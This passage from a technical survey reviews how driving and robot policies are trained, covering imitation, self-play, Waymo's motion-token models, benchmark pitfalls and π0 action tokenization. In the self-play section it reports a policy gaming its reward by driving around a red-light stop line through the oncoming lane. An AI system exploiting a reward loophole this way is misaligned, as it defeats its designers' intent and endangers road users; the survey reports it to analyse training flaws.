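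Interaction isn't always necessary, though. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that learns from recordings alone when the misleading cue is known to be the previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases, such as a policy that receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Unless an expert can be queried repeatedly, each case has so far needed its own remedy, and no one has shown that these remedies work in other cases.

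Some researchers blame the shift to unfamiliar situations that a policy's own actions lead to, rather than confusion about causes. Under either explanation, the policy relies on a cue that works only while a human is driving. Goff and colleagues did not test whether relying on such a cue contributed to their off-policy policy's failure, but its two-second history could have made this possible.

A year before de Haan's paper, the robotaxi company Waymo reported in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) that standard behaviour cloning could not handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples. Waymo's model had an easier task than openpilot's, because separate software interpreted the sensor data and drove the car along the path it chose.

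Bansal and colleagues therefore added artificial deviations from the recorded drives, and losses that penalised undesirable events and encouraged progress. They also randomly withheld information that might reveal past actions, according to de Haan and colleagues. The improved model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. Training on the deviations is still sequence prediction, since the model can learn to predict a return to the recorded path, but the penalties go beyond it. This is good evidence that predicting human driving was not enough for the models of 2018, though it might have been enough with more data or a larger network.

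### Gigaflow: learning without human drivers

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained the policy for Apple's Gigaflow by self-play, without any recordings of human driving. Copies of the policy control all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulated town, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. The simulator ran 38,400 such worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. In under ten days, eight graphics processors simulated 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of continuous driving. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000.

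This was possible partly because the simulation contains no camera pictures. The policy, a network of only 3 million parameters, receives the positions, sizes and velocities of nearby road users, together with a map. It learns by reinforcement learning from a reward with nine terms. A driver gains a point for reaching each destination or waypoint. It loses points for collisions, for leaving the road, for crossing a stop line at a red light, for uncomfortable acceleration and for reversing. Smaller terms encourage it to keep to its lane, drive in the right direction and make progress. For a collision at speed v, in metres per second, the reward is

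R = −(α + 0.1v)

Each driver gets a random value of α between 0 and 3. In a crash at 10 metres per second, a driver with α = 3 loses four points. A driver with α = 0 loses only one, which reaching a single waypoint would make up for. Most of the other weights vary similarly. The policy receives its own driver's weights but not the others', so it has to cope with both cautious and reckless neighbours. For the final tests, the researchers could choose the weights of a careful driver.

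Some skills took a lot of training to appear. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million training steps (each step is one decision by one driver), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 100 billion steps, all of them got through reliably.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on the benchmarks' driving data. On nuPlan, which uses maps and traffic from real cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored between 92 and 99, ahead of all the expert programs tested. CARLA is a weaker test of generalization because the policy had trained in Gigaflow on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

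The third benchmark, Waymax, contains 44,097 short scenes from Waymo's recordings and allows a direct comparison with policies that learned to imitate people.

| Policy | Average distance from the human's path | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with driving off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2.26 m | 4.59% | 1.11% |
| Wayformer, a motion-prediction model | 2.38 m | 10.68% | 7.89% |
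| Gigaflow | 5.87 m | 0.43% | 0.43% |

As in comma.ai's experiment, the policies that stayed closest to the human recordings were not the safest. Gigaflow's developers reviewed its 187 collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. But simple programs controlled the other cars, so the benchmark doesn't show how people would react to a driver like Gigaflow.

In a final test, copies of the policy drove among themselves and averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers mention for reference that Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The two figures are hardly comparable, because all the simulated drivers had the same careful settings, and the researchers removed the random disturbances from the cars' movements and made every vehicle seem slightly larger to the others.

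Gigaflow is strong evidence that predicting human driving is not necessary for making good driving decisions in simulation. But people supplied knowledge through the maps and the reward. The engineers limited red lights to ten seconds, because a long wait could have made it worthwhile to run them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that claims about real roads would require methods for transferring the policy from simulation, and that they largely left out perception.

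*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to fill that gap. It first trains a teacher by self-play with exact positions, as Gigaflow did. A student that receives only simulated camera images then learns through DAgger to predict the teacher's actions. After a light adaptation of its vision, the student also drove robustly from real-world observations. The student still learns by prediction, but the expert it learns from was trained by reinforcement learning.

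### Rules that self-play does not discover

Avoiding collisions does not determine which driver should go first. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their policies scored 17 to 30 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. The kinds of failure are more informative than these scores, which are weak evidence against Gigaflow's method because the networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had 57 and 630 years of practice instead of 9,500.

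One policy learned to avoid the penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light by driving around it in the oncoming lane, since the line covered only the lane entering the junction. This behavior accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others came from a difference between CARLA's rules and those used in training.

The policy also yielded differently from human drivers. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. At crossings, the policy stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually drove behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove in front.

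A more detailed reward could correct some of this, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded properly. Recordings of human drivers contain many examples of proper yielding, which is a good reason to keep some imitation in training.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much is needed. Their reward is simple: 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first train a small policy by behaviour cloning, then freeze it and use it as an anchor during self-play. The training loss is

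loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × average of KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at a narrow gap the anchor waits 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time. A policy that waits half the time has a divergence of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. If it waits only 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.36. The average covers situations that the policy reaches during practice, so the anchor can influence the policy in situations that the recorded drives don't include.

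The policies then drove among replayed recordings of human traffic. The comparison model, SMART, learned to imitate human driving and then trained on its own rollouts.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Driving off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
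| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions to a third, though the policy left the road more often. A policy trained only to imitate the same half hour did very badly. This suggests that self-play taught most of the skill and the recordings mainly taught the conventions. But the other drivers in the test were replayed from recordings and couldn't react, so the result shows only whether the policy fits in with what they had already done. Even self-play without the half hour of human driving took its starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic.

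The human driving used for training can come from a different city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human driving in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore, where people drive on the left. Their method, NOMAD, builds a simulator from the new city's map, speed limits and traffic density, and trains the policy in it by self-play. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the Boston policy except where the new conditions make a change worthwhile.

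The Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore tests without adaptation, and in over 90% after self-play. Its score for similarity to local human driving also rose, from 0.679 to about 0.765, although training had used no recordings from Singapore. Much of the difference between driving in the two cities must therefore come from the roads themselves, and a policy can learn it through practice. But NOMAD still starts from human driving and stays anchored to it, so it shows only that local demonstrations are unnecessary. The tests were nine-second simulated scenes, and the success rate measures only whether the car reached its goal.

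## Waymo's motion models: driving as next-token prediction

Imitating human drivers wasn't enough for ChauffeurNet in 2018. Waymo's researchers have since returned to plain imitation with far more data, using the same next-token loss as a language model. Their tokens represent the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians instead of pixels. Both the forecasts and the simulated driving improved with scale, but the cars that carry Waymo's passengers rely on much more than prediction.

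### How movement becomes tokens

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) compares traffic to a conversation in which road users keep responding to each other. Separate perception software gives the model the map, the state of the traffic lights and the road users' recent positions. The model then predicts where each one will go, in half-second steps.

Each token describes one step by one road user. It records how much the step's two coordinates, roughly forward and sideways, have changed since the previous step. Each coordinate has 13 possible changes, so the vocabulary has 13 × 13 = 169 tokens, far fewer than Emu3.5's. This small vocabulary is enough because speeds usually change smoothly. If one unit of change were half a metre, a car that moved 5 metres straight ahead in one step and 4 in the next would have a forward change of −2 and a sideways change of 0. A car that keeps a steady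 speed on a straight road repeats the "no change" token.

Waymo's later models predict eight road users together. If S is the scene, aₜᵐ the token of road user m at step t, and Aₜ the tokens of all eight at that step, the probability of their joint movements is

P(A₁, …, A_T | S) = product over t = 1…T and m = 1…8 of P(aₜᵐ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

Each road user's next token depends on what all eight have done so far, but not on what the others do during the same half second. Seff and colleagues consider this realistic because a driver needs at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. Training uses teacher forcing, and each forecast is a rollout in which the model draws one token per road user at every step. The researchers acknowledge that errors can compound, but found that the forecasts were still good. They suspect that coarse tokens help by hiding small inaccuracies.

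MotionLM ranked first on Waymo's public benchmark for predicting pairs of interacting road users. The pair's predicted paths overlapped, as in a collision, 38% more often when the model didn't let the two respond to each other at every step.

Predicting in time order also matters for planning. Suppose an autonomous car is waiting behind another car. In recordings, when the rear car moves forward, the front car has usually moved first. A model that receives the rear car's whole future path can therefore infer that the front car will drive off, which makes moving forward look safe. MotionLM avoids this error because each prediction depends only on earlier steps. When Seff and colleagues let the model use the other road user's future path, its accuracy score rose from 0.410 to 0.427, but largely through predictions that made no sense as reactions. So a closer match with the recordings made the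 model less useful for planning. Seff and colleagues don't claim that MotionLM learns true causes.

### The effect of scale

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of this kind on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. They were trained to predict the next 11 seconds from five seconds of history. Predicting those 11 seconds for eight road users takes 176 tokens.

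As computing power grew, the loss fell along a power law, as it does for language models. For each computing budget C, the researchers also found the model size N and the number of training examples D that gave the lowest loss:

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. A language model trained with the same computation should be about 50 times larger than the driving model, so a driving model needs far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is because most driving is uneventful, so it takes many hours to collect the rare cases, and because driving may require less stored knowledge than language. They tested neither explanation. The small size helps because the model has to run quickly in a car.

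At the largest budgets, the improvement began to slow. A power law plus a constant fitted the results better than a power law alone:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows and the loss approaches L∞. This limit may come from the unpredictability of traffic, overlapping training examples, or the simplified scene description that the models receive. The study can't separate these causes.

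The researchers then tested whether the larger models also drove better. They briefly fine-tuned each one to output a path for the autonomous car alone, given a rough route. In a simulated drive of 30 seconds, the car repeated three steps every tenth of a second:

1. The model generated 128 possible paths.
2. A program scored each path by its average distance from the others, minus α times its extra progress along the route.
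3. The car followed the path with the lowest score for a tenth of a second.

The rule selects a typical path, favoring those that make progress. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, while models trained by imitation controlled the rest, which could react to the car. The number of failed drives fell steadily as pretraining compute grew.

This is strong evidence that predicting human driving at a larger scale can improve closed-loop driving as well as forecasts. But a drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The researchers report only the combined total, so we can't tell how far collisions fell. They also adjusted α separately for each model on the test scenarios, to make all the models equally assertive. They did not compare the models with rule-based planners or with policies trained on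 their own mistakes. They caution that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving.

A smaller experiment tested whether a model can learn to drive by watching others. Models trained only on the other road users learned to predict Waymo's car. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. This could make data much cheaper, although all the observations came from Waymo's vehicles.

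### Why open-loop scores can mislead

Two years earlier, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). They compared planners on nuPlan, which has both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop scores below come from the version in which other cars react.

| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
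|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, without information on other road users | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned corrections after two seconds | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though its only inputs were the centre line of its route and its own recent motion. It could not detect a pedestrian in front of it. IDM, a formula more than twenty years old for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, drove better than every learned planner.

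PDM-Hybrid shows one reason for the mismatch. The open-loop score covers an eight-second plan, but the simulated car acts only on the first two seconds. To build PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues kept PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and used a learned model to correct the rest. This doubled the open-loop score and left the driving unchanged. Much of the open-loop score therefore came from predictions the car never used.

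The benchmark may somewhat favour rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also reports that learned planners do well open-loop and struggle closed-loop, but it points out that the reacting cars follow a version of IDM themselves. Even when the other cars repeated their recorded movements instead, IDM scored 76 and PDM-Open 50. PDM-Closed has another advantage because it chooses its path with a scoring function much like the benchmark's.

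A model can also get a good open-loop score by continuing whatever its car is already doing. A version of PDM-Open given only the car's current motion scored 69, well above IDM. Adding two seconds of past motion raised this to 72 but cut the closed-loop score from 51 to 38. *VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding about AD-MLP, a simple network whose only input is the car's own motion. AD-MLP could match or beat the open-loop scores of complex systems that perceive the road.

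Baniodeh and colleagues argue that the earlier studies compared planners with different architectures and objectives, whereas they changed only the scale. This could explain much of the conflict. Two planners can have the same open-loop score even if one responds to traffic and the other extrapolates its own motion, but only the first will brake for a pedestrian. A larger version of the same model may just use the same cues better. The results from comma.ai and Gigaflow fit this explanation, because their drivers improved but matched human recordings less closely after the training method changed.

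Whether open-loop and closed-loop scores agree probably also depends on how the closed-loop test defines good driving. NuPlan heavily penalizes collisions and leaving the road, while Waymo's test also counts a drive as a failure if its progress differs too much from the human's. A closed-loop test that rewards resemblance to a human is more likely to agree with an open-loop one. Open-loop scores may therefore be useful for deciding how large to make a model, but they are a poor guide for choosing between training methods.

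### Traffic models trained on their own rollouts

Models of this type can also simulate traffic for testing other driving systems. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a model receives a map and about one second of history, then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The realism score measures how closely the statistics of the generated traffic match what happened. Collisions and driving off the road make up half the score's weight, and speed, distances, turning and red lights make up the rest.

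Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, describe three models that build on one another. SMART learns by ordinary next-token prediction, always starting from recorded movements. CAT-K then fine-tunes SMART on situations that its own predictions lead to:

1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token.
2. From the K most probable tokens, a program selects the one that keeps the road user closest to the recorded path.
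3. The next prediction starts from the position that this token leads to, which may differ slightly from the recording.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that lead back toward the recorded path.

The loss is still cross-entropy. The method resembles DAgger, with the recording in place of the expert, so no one has to label new situations. But a recording can correct only small deviations. If a simulated car has taken a different turn, the recorded path no longer shows what it should do next.

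SMART-R1 adds reinforcement learning. The model generates whole traffic scenes, and each scene's realism score r becomes its reward. Training uses the difference

A = r − 0.77

Training makes the movements in a scene that scores 0.79 (A = 0.02) more probable and those in a scene that scores 0.75 less probable. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. A second round of CAT-K training follows, because reinforcement learning can make the model lose some of what it learned from recordings.

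| Model | Training added | Realism score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Next-token prediction on recordings | 0.7814 | – |
| CAT-K | Prediction on its own rollouts | 0.7846 | 0.0032 |
| SMART-R1 | Reinforcement learning and more CAT-K | 0.7858 | 0.0012 |

Both gains are small, so plain next-token prediction accounts for nearly all of the final score. The gain from reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of better traffic than the other gain, because the reward was the same score used to rank the models. It also depended on the choice of algorithm. In a test on a small part of the data, three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms left the model worse than CAT-K training alone.

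Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, used another form of reinforcement learning that rewarded traffic for avoiding collisions and staying near the recorded paths. Their scores are not comparable with those in the table. With this training, SMART improved from 0.7591 to 0.7675, but CAT-K improved only from 0.7687 to 0.7688. This suggests that reinforcement learning corrects many of the same mistakes as practising prediction on the model's own rollouts, and adds little after it, at least on this measure.

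A denoising model, *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026), has since taken the lead with a score of 0.7878. It learns to generate movements by flow matching, then fine-tunes on its own rollouts. Before fine-tuning, it scored 0.7845, slightly below the 0.7852 of the best next-token model without such fine-tuning, so its lead doesn't show that flow matching is the better objective.

Hwang and colleagues also object that the benchmark compares each scene with a single recorded future. A model can score well by repeating the most common behaviour and leaving out rarer behaviour, such as U-turns. On their measure of variety, where higher is better, SMART scored 0.166 and CAT-K 0.149. Less variety is a drawback in a simulator, because a self-driving car also has to cope with unusual behaviour.

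### Predicting camera images as well

The models described so far rely on perception software to find road users. *DrivingGPT*, by Chen, Wang and Zhang, instead trains a 110-million-parameter model directly on front-camera images and driving actions, with one next-token loss for both. It represents each frame as 576 image tokens in the smaller of its two formats, and adds three action tokens for the car's forward movement, sideways movement and rotation. The model therefore learns to predict both what the camera will show and what the driver will do.

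An action token covers only the movement to the next frame. If each action contained a whole future path, it would overlap almost completely with the previous one, and the model could learn to copy the previous action without using the images. Even in the smaller format, 99.5% of the tokens describe images, so driving decisions make up a very small part of a loss summed over all tokens.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings, DrivingGPT scored 82.4 out of 100. A standard image network trained to output a path scored 77.8, and LAW, a planner that uses latent prediction, scored 82.7. DrivingGPT's score is good for such a simple method, but NAVSIM is only partly closed-loop. The model produces a four-second plan and receives no new images while a simulator carries it out, and the other road users don't react.

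To check whether DrivingGPT had merely learned to copy earlier actions, Chen and colleagues replaced parts of its plan with the car's last recorded movement. Copying the forward movement lowered the score to 53.5, and copying the rotation lowered it to 73.1, so the model had clearly learned to do more than repeat earlier actions. But it still received two seconds of past actions, from which it could infer the car's speed, so the test doesn't rule out subtler reliance on the car's own motion. More training data also didn't guarantee a better score. A model trained on 104,000 selected sequences scored 82.4, compared with 74.6 for one trained on 651,000 sequences of ordinary driving.

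Bartoccioni and colleagues used separate networks to predict video and generate a driving path. Their video model, VaViM, learned to predict the next token from more than 1,700 hours of YouTube driving videos, and then from a data mixture that included nuPlan and nuScenes. VaVAM adds a smaller network that uses VaViM's internal features to generate a three-second path by flow matching. The researchers preferred flow matching to action tokens because most recorded paths are nearly straight and sharp turns are rare. They trained the smaller network by behaviour cloning on about 100 hours of driving.

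Larger versions of VaViM generated better video, but the largest was worse than the smaller ones at separating roads, cars and pedestrians. Larger versions of VaVAM also had lower open-loop errors. Bartoccioni and colleagues tested the models in a photorealistic simulator that puts another vehicle on a collision course with the car. As the smallest model's training data grew, its open-loop error on nuScenes fell from 1.14 to 1.00 metres, but its collision rate in head-on scenarios rose from 44% to 50%. The largest model collided in 57% of these scenarios. The trend was uneven, since the medium-sized model's rate varied between 48% and 70%.

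These results weaken Waymo's explanation for the conflict over open-loop scores, because Bartoccioni and colleagues also varied only model size and the amount of data. Waymo had roughly 4,500 times as many hours of recorded driving, which may be the main difference. The tests also differed. In the head-on scenarios, a car that keeps to the usual path crashes, and Bartoccioni and colleagues suspect larger models learned to follow that path more rigidly. VaVAM seldom braked to a stop, even for a bus stopped in the road. It hit stationary obstacles in 41% of tests, while two simple programs that braked for any object detected ahead hit them in 6% and 10%.

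Collision rates alone can also mislead. One faulty version of VaVAM got a very high safety score because it left the road before reaching the other vehicle. The researchers therefore also measured distance from the intended path and progress toward the destination.

### What Waymo's cars use

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the Waymo Driver, the system in the company's driverless cars. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can signal that the car should turn around even though the lane is clear. A third network, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate a path for the car.

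The networks exchange learned representations and can all be trained together. But they also produce structured outputs, such as a list of objects and a map of the road. Engineers can use these outputs to check whether a planned path is safe, run simulations efficiently and calculate rewards.

Waymo now trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, and human driving is no longer the main source of data. A separate model, the Critic, finds poor driving in records of real trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives as new training examples. The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so smaller ones learn to reproduce their behaviour. A separate onboard validation layer checks the learned model's paths.

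The simulator also draws on video prediction. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive scenes, which was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather, the other road users or the car's own actions, and can simulate events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado. Waymo's examples look realistic, but the company gave no measurements of how accurately the simulated traffic reacts.

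The real-world safety record is much stronger evidence than any of the simulations. Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that Waymo's cars drove more than 170 million miles (270 million kilometres) without a human driver through December 2025. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, they had 82 to 92% fewer crashes in three categories: those with any injury, those with a serious injury or death, and those that set off an airbag. Waymo made this comparison itself. The comparison also covers the whole system, including the sensors, the reinforcement learning and the safety check, so it can't show how well a model trained only by prediction would drive.

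Waymo has published the design and scaling results of its research models, but it describes the deployed system in much less detail. It does not specify whether the Driver uses MotionLM's tokens, how much of the Driver's training is prediction rather than reinforcement learning, how often the validation layer rejects a path, or what the car does when that happens.

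## The π0 robot models: actions as tokens or as continuous values

Waymo's models represent half a second of a car's movement with one token from a vocabulary of 169, but a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, may need 14 target values 50 times a second, or 350 every half second. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, has tried two ways of predicting these values. Its π0 model generates them as continuous values by flow matching, while π0-FAST predicts them as tokens, one after another, as a language model predicts text. Both models learn by behaviour cloning, so comparing them helps show how much the form of the prediction matters.

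### Actions cut into bins

Google's RT-1 (2022) divided the range of each action coordinate into 256 equal bins and used the bin number as a token. RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA (2024) then taught pretrained vision-language models to output such tokens (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, 2026). The resulting vision-language-action models, or VLAs, take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. This approach is attractive because the model has already learned from the web what a spoon looks like, and the next-token loss stays the same.

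The bins are fairly precise. If a coordinate ranges over 10 centimetres, each bin is 0.4 mm wide, so its centre is at most 0.2 mm from the true value. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a high control rate is a bigger problem. At 50 actions a second, most tokens hardly differ from the token for the same joint one step earlier.

The higher the action rate, the less each token adds to what the model could have guessed from the previous one. Suppose a joint moves across 100 of its 256 bins in a second. At 50 actions a second, it moves two bins per step. A model could ignore the cameras and spread its probability evenly over the five bins centred on the joint's last position. Its loss would be ln 5 = 1.61 per token, compared with ln 256 = 5.55 for an even guess over all the bins. At five actions a second, the joint moves 20 bins per step, so the model would have to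 spread its probability over 41 bins, and its loss would be ln 41 = 3.71.

Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small transformer that had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They kept the curves the same but varied the sampling from 25 to 800 steps. The model did well with few steps, but its error rose steeply as the number grew, until the model only repeated its first value. On real robots, policies trained on binned actions made no progress on clearing a table at 20 actions a second or folding a T-shirt at 50.

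This resembles the copying that de Haan and colleagues found, but here the model copies from earlier parts of its own answer. Teacher forcing supplies the correct version of those parts during training, so the training loss does little to make the model learn anything beyond copying.

### π0: generating a second of movement at once

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) represents actions as continuous values instead of tokens. The model builds on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and adds an "action expert", a separate set of 300 million parameters for the robot's joint positions and actions. It receives two or three camera images, an instruction and the current joint positions. It then starts from 50 random actions and refines them together in ten flow-matching steps. The 50 actions form an action chunk, which lasts one second at the highest control rate.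 The ten steps take little compute because the large backbone processes the images only once and only the small expert runs at every step.

Pretraining used public datasets and about 10,000 hours of demonstrations covering seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks. For difficult tasks, the researchers trained the model further on selected demonstrations, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest.

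Even without this further training, π0 beat OpenVLA and Octo on all five tasks in the first test, with ten trials per task. It was almost perfect at folding shirts and at the easier of two table-clearing tasks. Black and colleagues had retrained OpenVLA and Octo on π0's data, but the test still doesn't show that continuous values are better than tokens, because OpenVLA also predicted one action at a time instead of a chunk and was trained for fewer steps. A version of π0 trained for no more steps than the other two models also beat them, as did a much smaller version with no vision-language pretraining.

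### π0-FAST: fewer tokens that say more

Pertsch and colleagues kept next-token prediction and changed the tokens. Their tokenizer, FAST, borrows a method from JPEG image compression, which describes a signal as a sum of waves and drops the waves that contribute little. It converts a one-second chunk in five steps:

1. It rescales each coordinate so that nearly all values lie between −1 and 1.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each coordinate, which replaces the values over time with the strengths of slow and fast waves.
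3. It multiplies the strengths by 10 and rounds them to whole numbers, so that weak waves become zero.
4. It writes the numbers in one list, with the slowest waves of all coordinates first.
5. It shortens the list by byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent combinations of neighbouring numbers a token of their own.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, write out the transform. For T values a₀ to a_T₋₁, the strength of wave u is

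c_u = s_u × sum over t of a_t × cos(π(2t + 1)u / 2T)

where s₀ = √(1/T) and s_u = √(2/T) for the other waves.

For example, a chunk might cover four time steps and two joints. The first joint moves through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the second stays at 0.2. The strengths are 0.80, −0.45, 0 and −0.03 for the first joint, and 0.40, 0, 0 and 0 for the second. After step 3 they are 8, −4, 0, 0 and 4, 0, 0, 0. The combined list is 8, 4, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. If byte-pair encoding has a token for five zeros in a row, the chunk needs four tokens instead of the eight that binning would use. Reversing the procedure gives 0.14, 0.29, 0.51 and 0.66 for the first joint, a slightly smaller range than the original movement.

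Longer and faster chunks contain more repetition, so they shrink further. The table gives the average number of tokens for one second of movement.

| Recordings | Values per action | Actions per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, a public dataset | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| Droid | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

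Except at the lowest control rate, FAST uses roughly 30 tokens per arm regardless of the rate. Policies trained with FAST learned the two tasks on which binning had failed. FAST also greatly improved OpenVLA's T-shirt folding, so the benefit isn't specific to π0. Policies trained without the byte-pair step did worse, but still better than those trained with binning.

π0-FAST matched π0 when trained on the same large mixture of data, and used a fifth of the computing time. It also managed the hardest task, taking clothes from a basket and folding them. On small datasets, the two models performed about equally. In tests with Droid, π0-FAST followed instructions more closely than π0, which often failed to follow them.

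The drawback of π0-FAST is that it generates actions slowly. It takes about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, while π0 takes about 100 on the same graphics processor. π0-FAST is slower because it usually has to generate 30 to 60 tokens in sequence, each with the full language model of 2 billion parameters. Pertsch and colleagues found that this did not reduce success on their stationary tasks, though it made the tests much slower. The delay would probably be too long for a fast task such as catching a ball.

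### Knowledge insulation

π0's slow learning and poor attention to instructions may have the same cause. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, blame the action expert, which starts with random weights. Training passes its errors back into the backbone, where they can damage what the model learned from the web. In one of their examples, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Freezing the backbone protects it but doesn't work either, because nothing in its original training prepared it for controlling a robot.

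Driess and colleagues instead trained the backbone on tokens and the action expert on continuous values, both at once:

loss = cross-entropy on text and FAST tokens + flow-matching error of the action expert

The second term adjusts only the expert. The researchers call the method knowledge insulation because the expert can use the backbone's internal features, but its errors can't change them. The backbone also continues to train on captions and questions about images. When the robot is running, only the expert generates actions, so the tokens add no delay.

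The insulated model learned to clear a table as quickly as π0-FAST, while π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. π0-FAST took twice as long to finish the task because it generates actions slowly. In a kitchen that none of the models had trained in, the insulated model was clearly the best at opening a drawer and putting objects in it.

The differences were smaller on public benchmarks. The table shows average scores out of 1 for Droid, a test on a real arm, and percentage success rates for LIBERO, a simulator.

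| Test | π0 | π0-FAST | Insulated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droid | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| LIBERO, new arrangements | 96.8 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| LIBERO, different objects | 98.8 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO, different goals | 95.8 | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 85.2 | 60.2 | 85.8 |

Each Droid score has a margin of ±0.09, so that test doesn't show a clear difference between the models. The clearest difference is π0-FAST's poor result on long tasks.

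Removing the barrier between expert and backbone while keeping both losses made a model trained on many robots worse, but a model trained only on the table-clearing robot still did well. Training with plain bins instead of FAST tokens gave better results than training with continuous values alone, but worse results than FAST. So next-token prediction helped the model learn features for control even though a denoiser produced every action. The insulated model still ignored some instructions, which Driess and colleagues attribute to correlations in the recordings. For example, if the robot always clears the plate first in the recordings, the model can learn to do so without using the instruction.

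### Tokens and continuous values on the same backbone

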